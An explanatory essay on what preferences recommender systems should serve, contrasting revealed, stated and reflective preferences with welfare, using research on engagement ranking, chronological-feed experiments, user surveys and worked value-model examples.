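# What "preferences" should recommender systems serve? The essay by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani and the debate around it

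## The essay and the assumption it criticises: that choices reveal what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large set to show a particular user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) use recommender systems to fill their feeds, and Spotify, Netflix and Amazon use them to suggest songs, films and products. Anyone who builds one has to decide what counts as a good choice for the user. An obvious answer is "whatever the user wants". To find out what that is, platforms rely mostly on behaviour, such as what people click, watch, like and share.

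Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani questioned this practice in "What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?", an essay published on Medium on 11 March 2022 in the series Understanding Recommenders. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Four other CHAI researchers, Michael Dennis, Smitha Milli, Adam Gleave and Micah Carroll, gave feedback during the writing. According to CHAI's 2022 notice of the essay, it argues that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices. This account of the essay's content relies on that notice, papers that cite the essay and other publications by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani.

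The thesis is that two separate inferences are invalid: the one from what people do to what they prefer, and the one from what they prefer to their welfare (how well their lives go for them). People can choose something they don't want, and they can also want something that harms them.

Later in 2022, Stray returned to the point with Halevy and other co-authors from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The paper discusses social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The theory starts from each person's preferences, and the paper cites the essay on the difficulty of determining what those preferences are, "both in theory and in practice". It adds that a person may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, may have lowered their expectations, or may want something that nobody offers.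 Researchers still cite the essay in broader work on AI, such as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them.

### How a platform ranks a feed

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to score one by one each time somebody opens the app. Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design that many real systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough algorithm then retrieves a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. For each candidate, a slower model predicts engagement, meaning user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting or spending time watching. It bases these predictions on how similar users responded to similar items. A formula called the value model, usually a weighted sum, combines the predictions into one score per item, and the highest-scoring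 items go to the top. Many systems then adjust the ranking to avoid problems such as ten posts in a row from the same source.

Suppose a value model ranks two candidates, giving 1 point for a like, 5 for a comment and 1 for each minute of viewing. The weights and predictions are invented.

| Prediction for this user | Weight | Recipe video | Political quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
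| Probability of a comment | 5 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Expected minutes of viewing | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The quarrel ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and will probably watch it for less time. If the platform cuts the weight on comments from 5 to 1, the recipe ranks higher, with a score of 0.92 against 0.75, even though nothing about the user has changed. The weights reflect the platform's judgement about which actions matter, and that judgement can't be derived from the predictions, however accurate they are.

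Real value models have more terms than this. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) reproduces a sample formula from another essay by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, on how platform recommenders work. In the formula as Brown reports it, a share counts for 10, a comment for 3 and a like for 1, and an item loses points if it is probably clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray note that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Engagement predictions are still the core of the ranking on most large platforms.

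### Revealed preference and what the inference needs

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the rule that if a person chooses x when y was available, the person prefers x to y. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for the theory of consumer demand, where x and y are baskets of goods that a shopper could afford at the going prices. He also required consistency, meaning that a shopper who picks x when y is affordable should not pick y on another day when x is affordable. An economist could then work from purchases alone, without considering the shopper's state of mind.

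*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies Samuelson's term to recommender systems. In a feed, x is the video somebody watched, and y is anything else they could have done at that moment, such as scrolling past, opening something else or closing the app.

Choosing x over y shows a preference for x only if the person knew y was available, had correct beliefs about both, had enough self-control to act on their preference, and had at least one option worth preferring. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues discuss these conditions in a later paper, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024). They define revealed preferences as choices among the options people notice, and contrast them with the choices people would make with adequate information, richer options and sufficient self-control.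 They think feeds often fail to meet these conditions, and examples are easy to find.

People can't choose options they aren't aware of. For example, a woman may follow her local choir, but the ranking puts its concert notice two hundred posts down and she never scrolls that far. She didn't click on the notice, but that is no evidence that she preferred the posts she saw.

Choices based on false beliefs are just as common. If a man clicks on a headline that promises news about his pension and finds an advertisement, his click shows what he expected to find. YouTube's history suggests that this problem matters at scale. In 2012 the company stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks fell in the short term, but long-term retention (how much users keep coming back over weeks or months) rose, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content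 Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop between researchers and platform staff.

There is experimental evidence for failures of self-control, such as when a student means to close an app at eleven and is still scrolling at one. Brown draws on an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Even without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. If people's earlier use had shown how much they wanted to use their phones, it would be hard to explain why so many of them chose to limit it. Addiction is the extreme case. By Samuelson's rule, a user who checks for new likes forty times a day, and hates doing it, reveals a preference for checking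 each time.

The options themselves may be poor. Somebody who wants calm reporting on a planning dispute in their town opens the feed, finds only people shouting about it, and watches the least unpleasant clip. We can infer that they preferred that clip to the others, but not that they preferred it to the report they wanted, which wasn't available. After a few months they may stop hoping for reporting, and by then the platform has recorded a steady viewer of quarrels who never searches for anything else.

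People with different motives can leave similar traces in a platform's logs. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and then watches another for twelve seconds, and offers six explanations. The user may enjoy videos like the second and want more, or may have no real preference and have stopped because it was eye-catching. They may think such videos are a waste of time and prefer the kind they skipped, or think both kinds are a waste and want a third. They may also have been talking to their spouse, or hate-watching. Amartya Sen made the general objection in the 1970s, arguing that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed, and would need introspection and discussion to find out.

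A defender of behavioural data can fairly answer that platforms draw on thousands of viewings, so the accidents on Brown's list, such as conversations with spouses, average out. But weak self-control pushes behaviour in the same direction every time, so more data only reinforces the platform's mistaken estimate of what people want.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how far wrong a platform can go in this way. It assumes a platform that aims only to benefit its users, and whose only mistake is to treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

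The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self is hooked with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gains v on average from each item it wants, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere.

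A session therefore has two stretches. The user first consumes items that the reflective self wants: one for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−q) items on average. Each brings a net gain of v−W. Then comes a stretch in which the reflective self would like to leave but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1−p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the two stretches gives:

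Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The platform could then choose content that is harder and harder to put down, with nothing else changed.

| p | Expected length if the user visits | Expected net benefit of visiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
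| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

Between the top row and the middle one, sessions grow by half and the user loses three quarters of the benefit. In the bottom row, a visit does more harm than good. A user who foresees this stays away, so the platform records a session length of zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues count the benefit as zero rather than negative. At p = 5/6, sessions average ten items and the net benefit is zero. Session length rises up to that point and then collapses, so a platform that maximises length will aim for it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever content varies only in p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. This is puzzling for the platform, because engagement climbs with every change until the user quits "cold turkey".

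Engagement can also be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host at a party who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without wondering. In the model, salad corresponds to content with a higher q, which the reflective self goes on wanting for longer. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.8, the expected session length is six items and the benefit is 4. If the platform raises q to 0.875, the expected length rises to 9 and the benefit to 7. Raising p to 0.8 instead, as before, also gives a length of 9, but a benefit of 1. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which change it has made.

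Moreish content can benefit users if it is also better content. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The net benefit is then 5 when p is zero, rises to 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Up to p = 0.5, more engagement means a better-served user. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which also models users whose choices depart from their stated preferences, refers to scholars who call continued reliance on revealed preferences "indefensible". The two-selves model does not support so strong a claim. In the model, engagement is a good guide for some kinds of content and a bad one for others, and session length alone does not show which kind a platform has.

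Serving users better does not always require a platform to give up engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) models a platform that can show several items at once and learns from what users pick. In this model, a sufficiently patient platform comes close to the best achievable result on both engagement and users' benefit by placing riskier items, which a few users might value highly, next to popular ones.

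The two-selves model has weaknesses of its own. It assumes without argument that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, a philosophical claim that some people would dispute. It also leaves out habit, so yesterday's scrolling has no effect on what the user wants today. And it requires the user to estimate correctly what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates their own p would keep coming back in the case shown in the bottom row of the table, and lose 4 each time.

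### The defence of behavioural data

Platforms still have good reasons to use behaviour. Stray and colleagues call it a proxy, but acknowledge that platforms can collect many orders of magnitude more of it than data from surveys or paid raters. Past behaviour also predicts future behaviour well. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry largely abandoned systems that drew on users' ratings because they were less effective at predicting what users would do. That comparison is somewhat circular, because past behaviour has an advantage in predicting behaviour whether or not it reflects what people want.

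Experiments with chronological feeds provide better evidence. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first and makes no prediction about the user. If engagement ranking gave people things they did not want, one might expect them to be at least as happy to use a feed without it. Cunningham and colleagues collect the published results:

- In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. Their time on the site was down by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended.
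- In 2020 a similar change reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, on average over about three months.
- Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016. A 2022 paper found that they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

Several platforms told the same workshop that users in their long-running chronological-feed groups also returned less often, and that the gap lasted for months or years. The results come from particular products at particular times, and the algorithms have changed since, but they are still credible evidence of how ranking affected use of those platforms.

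The experiments are weaker evidence about engagement specifically. The feeds that kept people longer were the full production rankings, which used quality signals and much else besides predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and some of them may have left for that reason (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). A chronological feed also leaves users to do the sorting. Lazar and colleagues, who are themselves critical of engagement ranking, consider this a substantial drawback because large networks become unmanageable and recent posts crowd out slightly older ones that matter more. An unsorted feed is easy to beat, and the experiments did not include a feed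 ranked by some better measure of what users want.

The effect also varies in strength. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid nearly 5,000 American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching the other way lowered it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but raised it in about a third of the months.

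Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from either switch. The algorithm therefore made the chronological users more engaged without making them detectably more satisfied with their lives. This fits the two-selves model but is weak support for it, because Cunningham and colleagues observe that ranking changes seldom affect measures of wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. The study could have missed a real benefit or a real harm. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow conservative activist accounts, and people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was off. This finding bears more directly on revealed preference, because it shows that whom a user follows depends partly on what the ranking showed them earlier, even though following looks like a deliberate choice.

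The main difficulty with all these experiments is that they measure time and use, and the dispute is about how to interpret those measures. Suppose a chronological feed shortens sessions from nine items to six. With the numbers used above, the user's benefit rises from 1 to 4 if the feed does this by lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5, but falls from 7 to 4 if it does this by lowering q from 0.875 to 0.8. The platform would see the same drop in session length in either case.

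Retention is harder to explain away than time spent as evidence of what users want. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, so a user who comes back expects to gain by it. An experiment at Facebook gives some support to the idea that retention tracks something engagement misses. The company removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The largest effects came from removing the terms aimed at clickbait and advertising farms. If Facebook had looked only at the first month, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own interests as well as its users'.

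But return visits are choices too, and the same conditions apply to them. People may come back out of habit, or because their friends are only on that platform. They may misjudge the downsides of a visit. Even a user who judges correctly will return whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so a platform that tracks only return visits cannot distinguish a user who gains 4 from one who gains 1.

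## Stated preferences: what platforms learn by asking

A platform can ask users whether they gained a lot or a little from a visit. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ways of collecting stated preferences. An item-level survey is a question about one item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. A user-level survey covers the whole experience, such as how satisfied the user was with their last session. A user control is a button or setting that changes what the user sees in future, such as "see less like this" or muting a word.

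Platforms usually survey a random sample of users. Controls, by contrast, are always available, so a small group of keen users provides much of the data, and some of them report or block posts to hurt an opponent. Likes don't count as stated preferences here, because other people can see them and users give them for social reasons. Meta notes that some users like a post and then click "Show Less" rather than "Show More".

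User-level surveys come closest to measuring welfare, but they are hard to use for ranking, because an answer about a whole month does not show which posts made the month better or worse. Even a very large survey may detect no effect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a new ranking meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Platforms that want to rank by what people say therefore rely mainly on item-level surveys.

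### Turning a few answers into a ranking

Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, is a recent example. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta picks viewings at random and asks the viewer "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers. Almost all viewings go unrated, so Meta trains a model on the answers to predict how any user would rate any video. Meta (2026) describes giving such a model the ranking system's engagement predictions as extra inputs to make up for the shortage of answers.

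The value model can then include the predicted answer with its own weight. In the earlier example of the recipe video and the political quarrel, a survey model might give the recipe a 60 per cent chance of a "worth my time" answer and the quarrel 45 per cent. These numbers are also invented. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Weight on the predicted answer | Recipe video | Political quarrel |
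|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.70 |

At a weight of 2, the platform is listening to its users and still puts the quarrel first.

The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only 4 per cent of the variation. If half of all answers are positive, a well-calibrated model with that accuracy will mostly give probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent, which is little better than a guess for any single viewing. The predictions can still improve a feed, because the ranking picks a few items out of hundreds and a small advantage on each pick adds up.

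There is some evidence that it does. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The workshop's 18 participants included staff from seven platforms, five of which already used item-level surveys in this way. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether such models correlate with retention.

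Companies have since published more results. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5.1 per cent of a short-video platform's main traffic. Watch time and satisfaction in questionnaires both rose. That is encouraging, but a week is short, and even the one-month result of Facebook's experiment with quality terms later reversed.

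*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction data and reports better "user satisfaction metrics" in a week-long test. But those metrics all measure behaviour: retention, time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, follows, forwards and comments. They don't settle whether users were more satisfied, since there would have been little reason to run the surveys if behaviour were a good enough measure of satisfaction.

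### One button as an anchor

A platform can also use a single control to estimate how strongly every other action indicates that a user values an item. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) does this with Twitter's "See less often" button. It treats whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and assumes that nobody presses the button on an item they value. The paper calls an action with a known link to value an anchor. The favourite button would be a worse anchor, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

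With that assumption, the value of items that drew some behaviour b is:

P(V = 1 | b) = 1 − P(press | b) / P(press | b, V = 0)

Suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 1 per cent of all notifications. They press it only on notifications they do not value, so an unvalued notification has a 2 per cent chance of a press. Now suppose users press the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they have clicked on. Dividing 1.4 by 2 suggests that 70 per cent of the clicked notifications are unvalued, so a click would be a sign that the user does not want the item.

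This is implausible, and Milli, Belli and Hardt found the same problem in Twitter's data. People tend to look at a thing before rejecting it, so they press the button more often after a click, however much they value the notification. If an unvalued notification has a 4 per cent chance of a press after a click, the unvalued share falls to 1.4/4, or 35 per cent. In the Twitter data, allowing for this raised the estimated probability that users valued what they clicked on from 0.316 to 0.652. The estimate was 0.772 for watching a video, 0.836 for following a link and 0.932 for replying.

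The method can also pick up combinations of behaviors that an ordinary weighted sum misses. Spending a long time in the app was a much stronger sign of value when the user had opened Twitter from the notification on their phone (0.906) than when they had clicked on the notification inside the app (0.641), since they were already using it.

The method's weak point is that nobody can observe the figure that corresponds to 4 per cent in the example. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated what they needed by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, which they call a rough heuristic. They applied the method to notifications, not to the main timeline, and judged it by whether the ordering of actions looked sensible. They proposed checking the estimates against survey answers but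 did not do so in the paper. The figure for replies particularly needs this check because, as they point out, people also reply out of anger.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 and asked them directly what they wanted to see. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the two sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, and judged the author's emotions and their own. If a tweet was political, they also judged its slant and its hostility to the other side.

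The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
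| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the engagement timeline was angrier than about two thirds of the tweets in the chronological one.

The last two rows matter most for the dispute over preferences. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection, so the audit does not show that engagement is a bad guide in general. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Yet engagement ranking keeps people on Twitter longer, so their behavior and their stated preferences seem to conflict, at least on politics.

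Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement timeline, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore show people more politics they already agree with.

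This was a simulation that used a very small pool of tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties by how hostile a tweet was, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

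Nobody used the rebuilt timeline, so the audit cannot show whether people would have come back to it. Recent experiments outside the companies do not settle this either. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked posts from 141 participants' own X feeds by values they had stated, but it asked them which feed reflected a given value, not which they would rather read. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was a field experiment with 9,386 users, but four of its five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase news knowledge.

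In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the ranking with broader statements, about users' basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They surveyed 715 American users of X and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. People's stated values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

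Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that did not match theirs. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted favourite. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm will show them more such posts, and the estimate of 0.932 for replies looks too high, at least outside notifications. But the evidence is thin. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagements, the analysis had 961 labelled engagements, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism causally.

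### Choosing quickly and choosing slowly

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is a small study that compared the two kinds of preference in the same people, Americans aged 18 to 24. Each person had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy or fiercely partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

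Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more than with other sources. In interviews, twenty people then each built a feed for one of three fictional users from fifteen posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most said they were aiming for balance and accuracy. Four built something close to an engagement feed. Two of them did so on purpose because they were thinking like a platform, and the other two did so because they could not tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

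The design exaggerates the gap. Kim and colleagues counted people as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality content and gave that type of content one coin or none. But an equal split of ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 each, so a post with one coin had received nearly an equal share. They also left out the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people explain it, so the study doesn't show how common such gaps are. It does show that many of these young people could describe and build a better feed than the one their reactions would have produced.

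The feeds they built were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, unlike the rebuilt Twitter timeline. The two results are compatible because the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the interviewees chose what would be good for somebody else, from a pool the researchers had balanced in advance.

### Objections to relying on answers

Survey answers depend on the wording of the question. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". On five-point scales, most people answer 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", with only one option below them. A company can also choose a question because the answers suit it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that it chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked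 its existing measures of misinformation. Different wordings measure different things, so a platform should decide which of them it cares about and say so. It makes a similar but less visible choice when it decides how much weight to give a comment.

People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly for this reason, but this meant participants no longer spoke for themselves. The Twitter audit is somewhat reassuring, because abuse of people's opponents remained in the rebuilt timeline. People who only wanted to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected that abuse along with abuse of their own side. They may still give flattering answers on other subjects, such as how much celebrity gossip they want.

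Low participation is a harder problem. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch any control apart from following accounts, but this is poor evidence that the rest are content. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Even rare signals can be useful. In 2022 Facebook found that using clicks on the "X" that hides a post cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent. Survey models can predict answers for users who never gave any, but the more they rely on engagement predictions, the more these users' "stated" preferences are guesses from behaviour.

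Finally, people may not know what they want until they see it. Item-level surveys partly avoid this problem because users answer them after seeing the item. But the surveys cannot measure what users think of items the platform never shows, and users rate posts one at a time, whereas the interviewees in the news study cared about the balance of the whole feed.

### Describing a feed in words

Platforms have begun to let people make broader requests. In October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests in plain language (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The same month, Substack added dials for more or less video and more long articles (Substack, *You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026).

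Written requests are limited because people do not foresee what they will want. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for building one's own feed, found that literal rules could not capture what users intended. For example, a person who mutes the word "election" may still want to know who won. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried an interactive interview that points out gaps and borderline cases in a user's description. Participants significantly preferred feeds built from these interviews, on the social network Bluesky, to feeds built from descriptions they had written without help.

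*Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, by Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, describes a trade-off between how much effort a system requires from users and how rich the information it gets from them is. Some participants in the workshop hoped that language models would make controls more popular, but others doubted that people who ignore a button would write full sentences.

The platform also decides which requests it will accept. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reports that when Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. People who wanted to see more of their friends could not use the controls to say so.

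## Reflective preferences: what people would want on consideration

People can type a request into a feed as thoughtlessly as they click, for example by asking for celebrity gossip on a bad day. Some critics of engagement ranking therefore appeal to reflective preferences, meaning what people would choose with good information, better options and enough self-control. Lazar and colleagues call these considered preferences and give the example of online outrage. Many users complain about it but engage with it anyway, perhaps because they underestimate how much it harms them over time, have nothing better to turn to, or give in to impulse.

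Unlike a stated preference, a reflective preference is hypothetical, and the person may never be able to express it. It also differs from welfare. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) lists the main philosophical accounts of a good life, which are based on pleasure, satisfied desires, or things that are worthwhile whether or not anybody wants them. A doctor who volunteers in a war zone may be well informed and self-controlled and still end up with less pleasure than if she had stayed at home. On the pleasure account, acting on her reflective preference has lowered her welfare.

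### Wanting not to want something

People also have preferences about their own preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have such a desire. He described three addicts. The unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, the willing addict is delighted with his craving, and the "wanton" addict never asks himself whether he wants the craving. All three take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same.

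Frankfurt also separated wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, in order to understand them, without wanting to take the drug.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin apply the idea to recommender systems. "Meta-preference" is another name for a second-order preference. They combine liking or disliking a thing with liking or disliking that fact about oneself:

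| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad of it | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that somebody enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure. Somebody who dislikes exercise and regrets it has a guilty hatred, while somebody who dislikes gossip intensely and is proud of it has a righteous hatred. Ashton and Franklin point out that people don't necessarily want to lose their guilty pleasures.

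Second-order preferences are attitudes people actually have, so they can be as ill-informed as any others. A woman may be ashamed of enjoying romance novels only because her friends sneer at them. On reflection, she might still want to read them but no longer feel ashamed.

### One user, several verdicts

Suppose a user called Ruth watches clips of people shouting about politics for an hour every night and regrets it every morning. The table gives invented examples of what a platform might conclude from each notion of preference.

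| Notion | Evidence | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | An hour of viewing each night | More clips |
| Stated preference, just after a clip | "Yes, that was worth my time" | More clips |
| Stated preference, next morning | "I want fewer of these" | Fewer clips |
| Second-order preference | She wishes she didn't enjoy them | Fewer clips, if she wants to lose the taste for them |
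| Reflective preference | What she would choose if she knew the cost to her sleep, had good reporting to hand and could stop when she liked | Perhaps the reporting, and a clip or two on Fridays |
| Welfare | How her life goes with and without the clips | Unclear: they cost her sleep, but they also led her to join a campaign she values |

Ruth's two stated preferences conflict, and Lyngs and colleagues ask whether the latest answer should count, or an average over the last day, week or year. One way to decide is to use her reflective preference, meaning whichever answer she formed under better conditions. That is not necessarily the morning answer, because Ruth is tired by then and may feel guiltier than the clips warrant.

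### The argument for serving reflective preferences

The case for ranking by reflective preferences runs roughly as follows:

1. A recommender system should serve the interests of the people who use it.
2. When people's behaviour departs from what they would choose with information, options and self-control, that hypothetical choice is the better guide to their interests.
3. Feeds often leave people short of information, options or self-control.
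4. Platforms can estimate reflective preferences well enough to improve on behaviour.

Platforms should therefore rank by reflective preferences where these conflict with behaviour. The evidence on clickbait and phone limits supports the third premise. Lazar and colleagues add that people hold values that clicks cannot express, such as wanting public debate to support democracy. The second and fourth premises are harder to defend.

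Reflective preferences are hard to estimate because nobody observes them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without assumptions about values, an observer cannot learn both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. Ruth's hour of viewing could come from somebody who loves the clips and is in full control, or from somebody who loathes them and has no control.

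Platforms can also supply some of the missing conditions and see what changes. A platform could show Ruth how many hours she spent on the clips last month, put a calm report on the same subject next to each one, and let her set that night's viewing limit in the afternoon. Her choices would still be imperfect evidence, but better evidence than the hour she spent watching.

Some doubt would remain about whether a suggestion will leave the user better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that a system in doubt should make no suggestion, or choose a conservative one less likely to do harm. This suits an app that suggests restaurants better than it suits a feed, which has to put something at the top, though a feed could still stop playing the next clip automatically.

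### Who decides what counts as reflection

Even a platform that could estimate preferences perfectly would have to decide which conditions make a preference reflective. Lyngs and colleagues explore this in a fictional dialogue between executives at a company whose app guides the lives of three billion people. The user researcher wants to minimise regret by asking users to look back over their activities and rate how well each matched what their ideal self would do. The libertarian calls it disrespectful to override people's present desires in favour of inferred ideal ones. The ethicist objects that regret is unreliable, because people who regret one life might have regretted the alternative more, and people with no regrets may not know what they missed.

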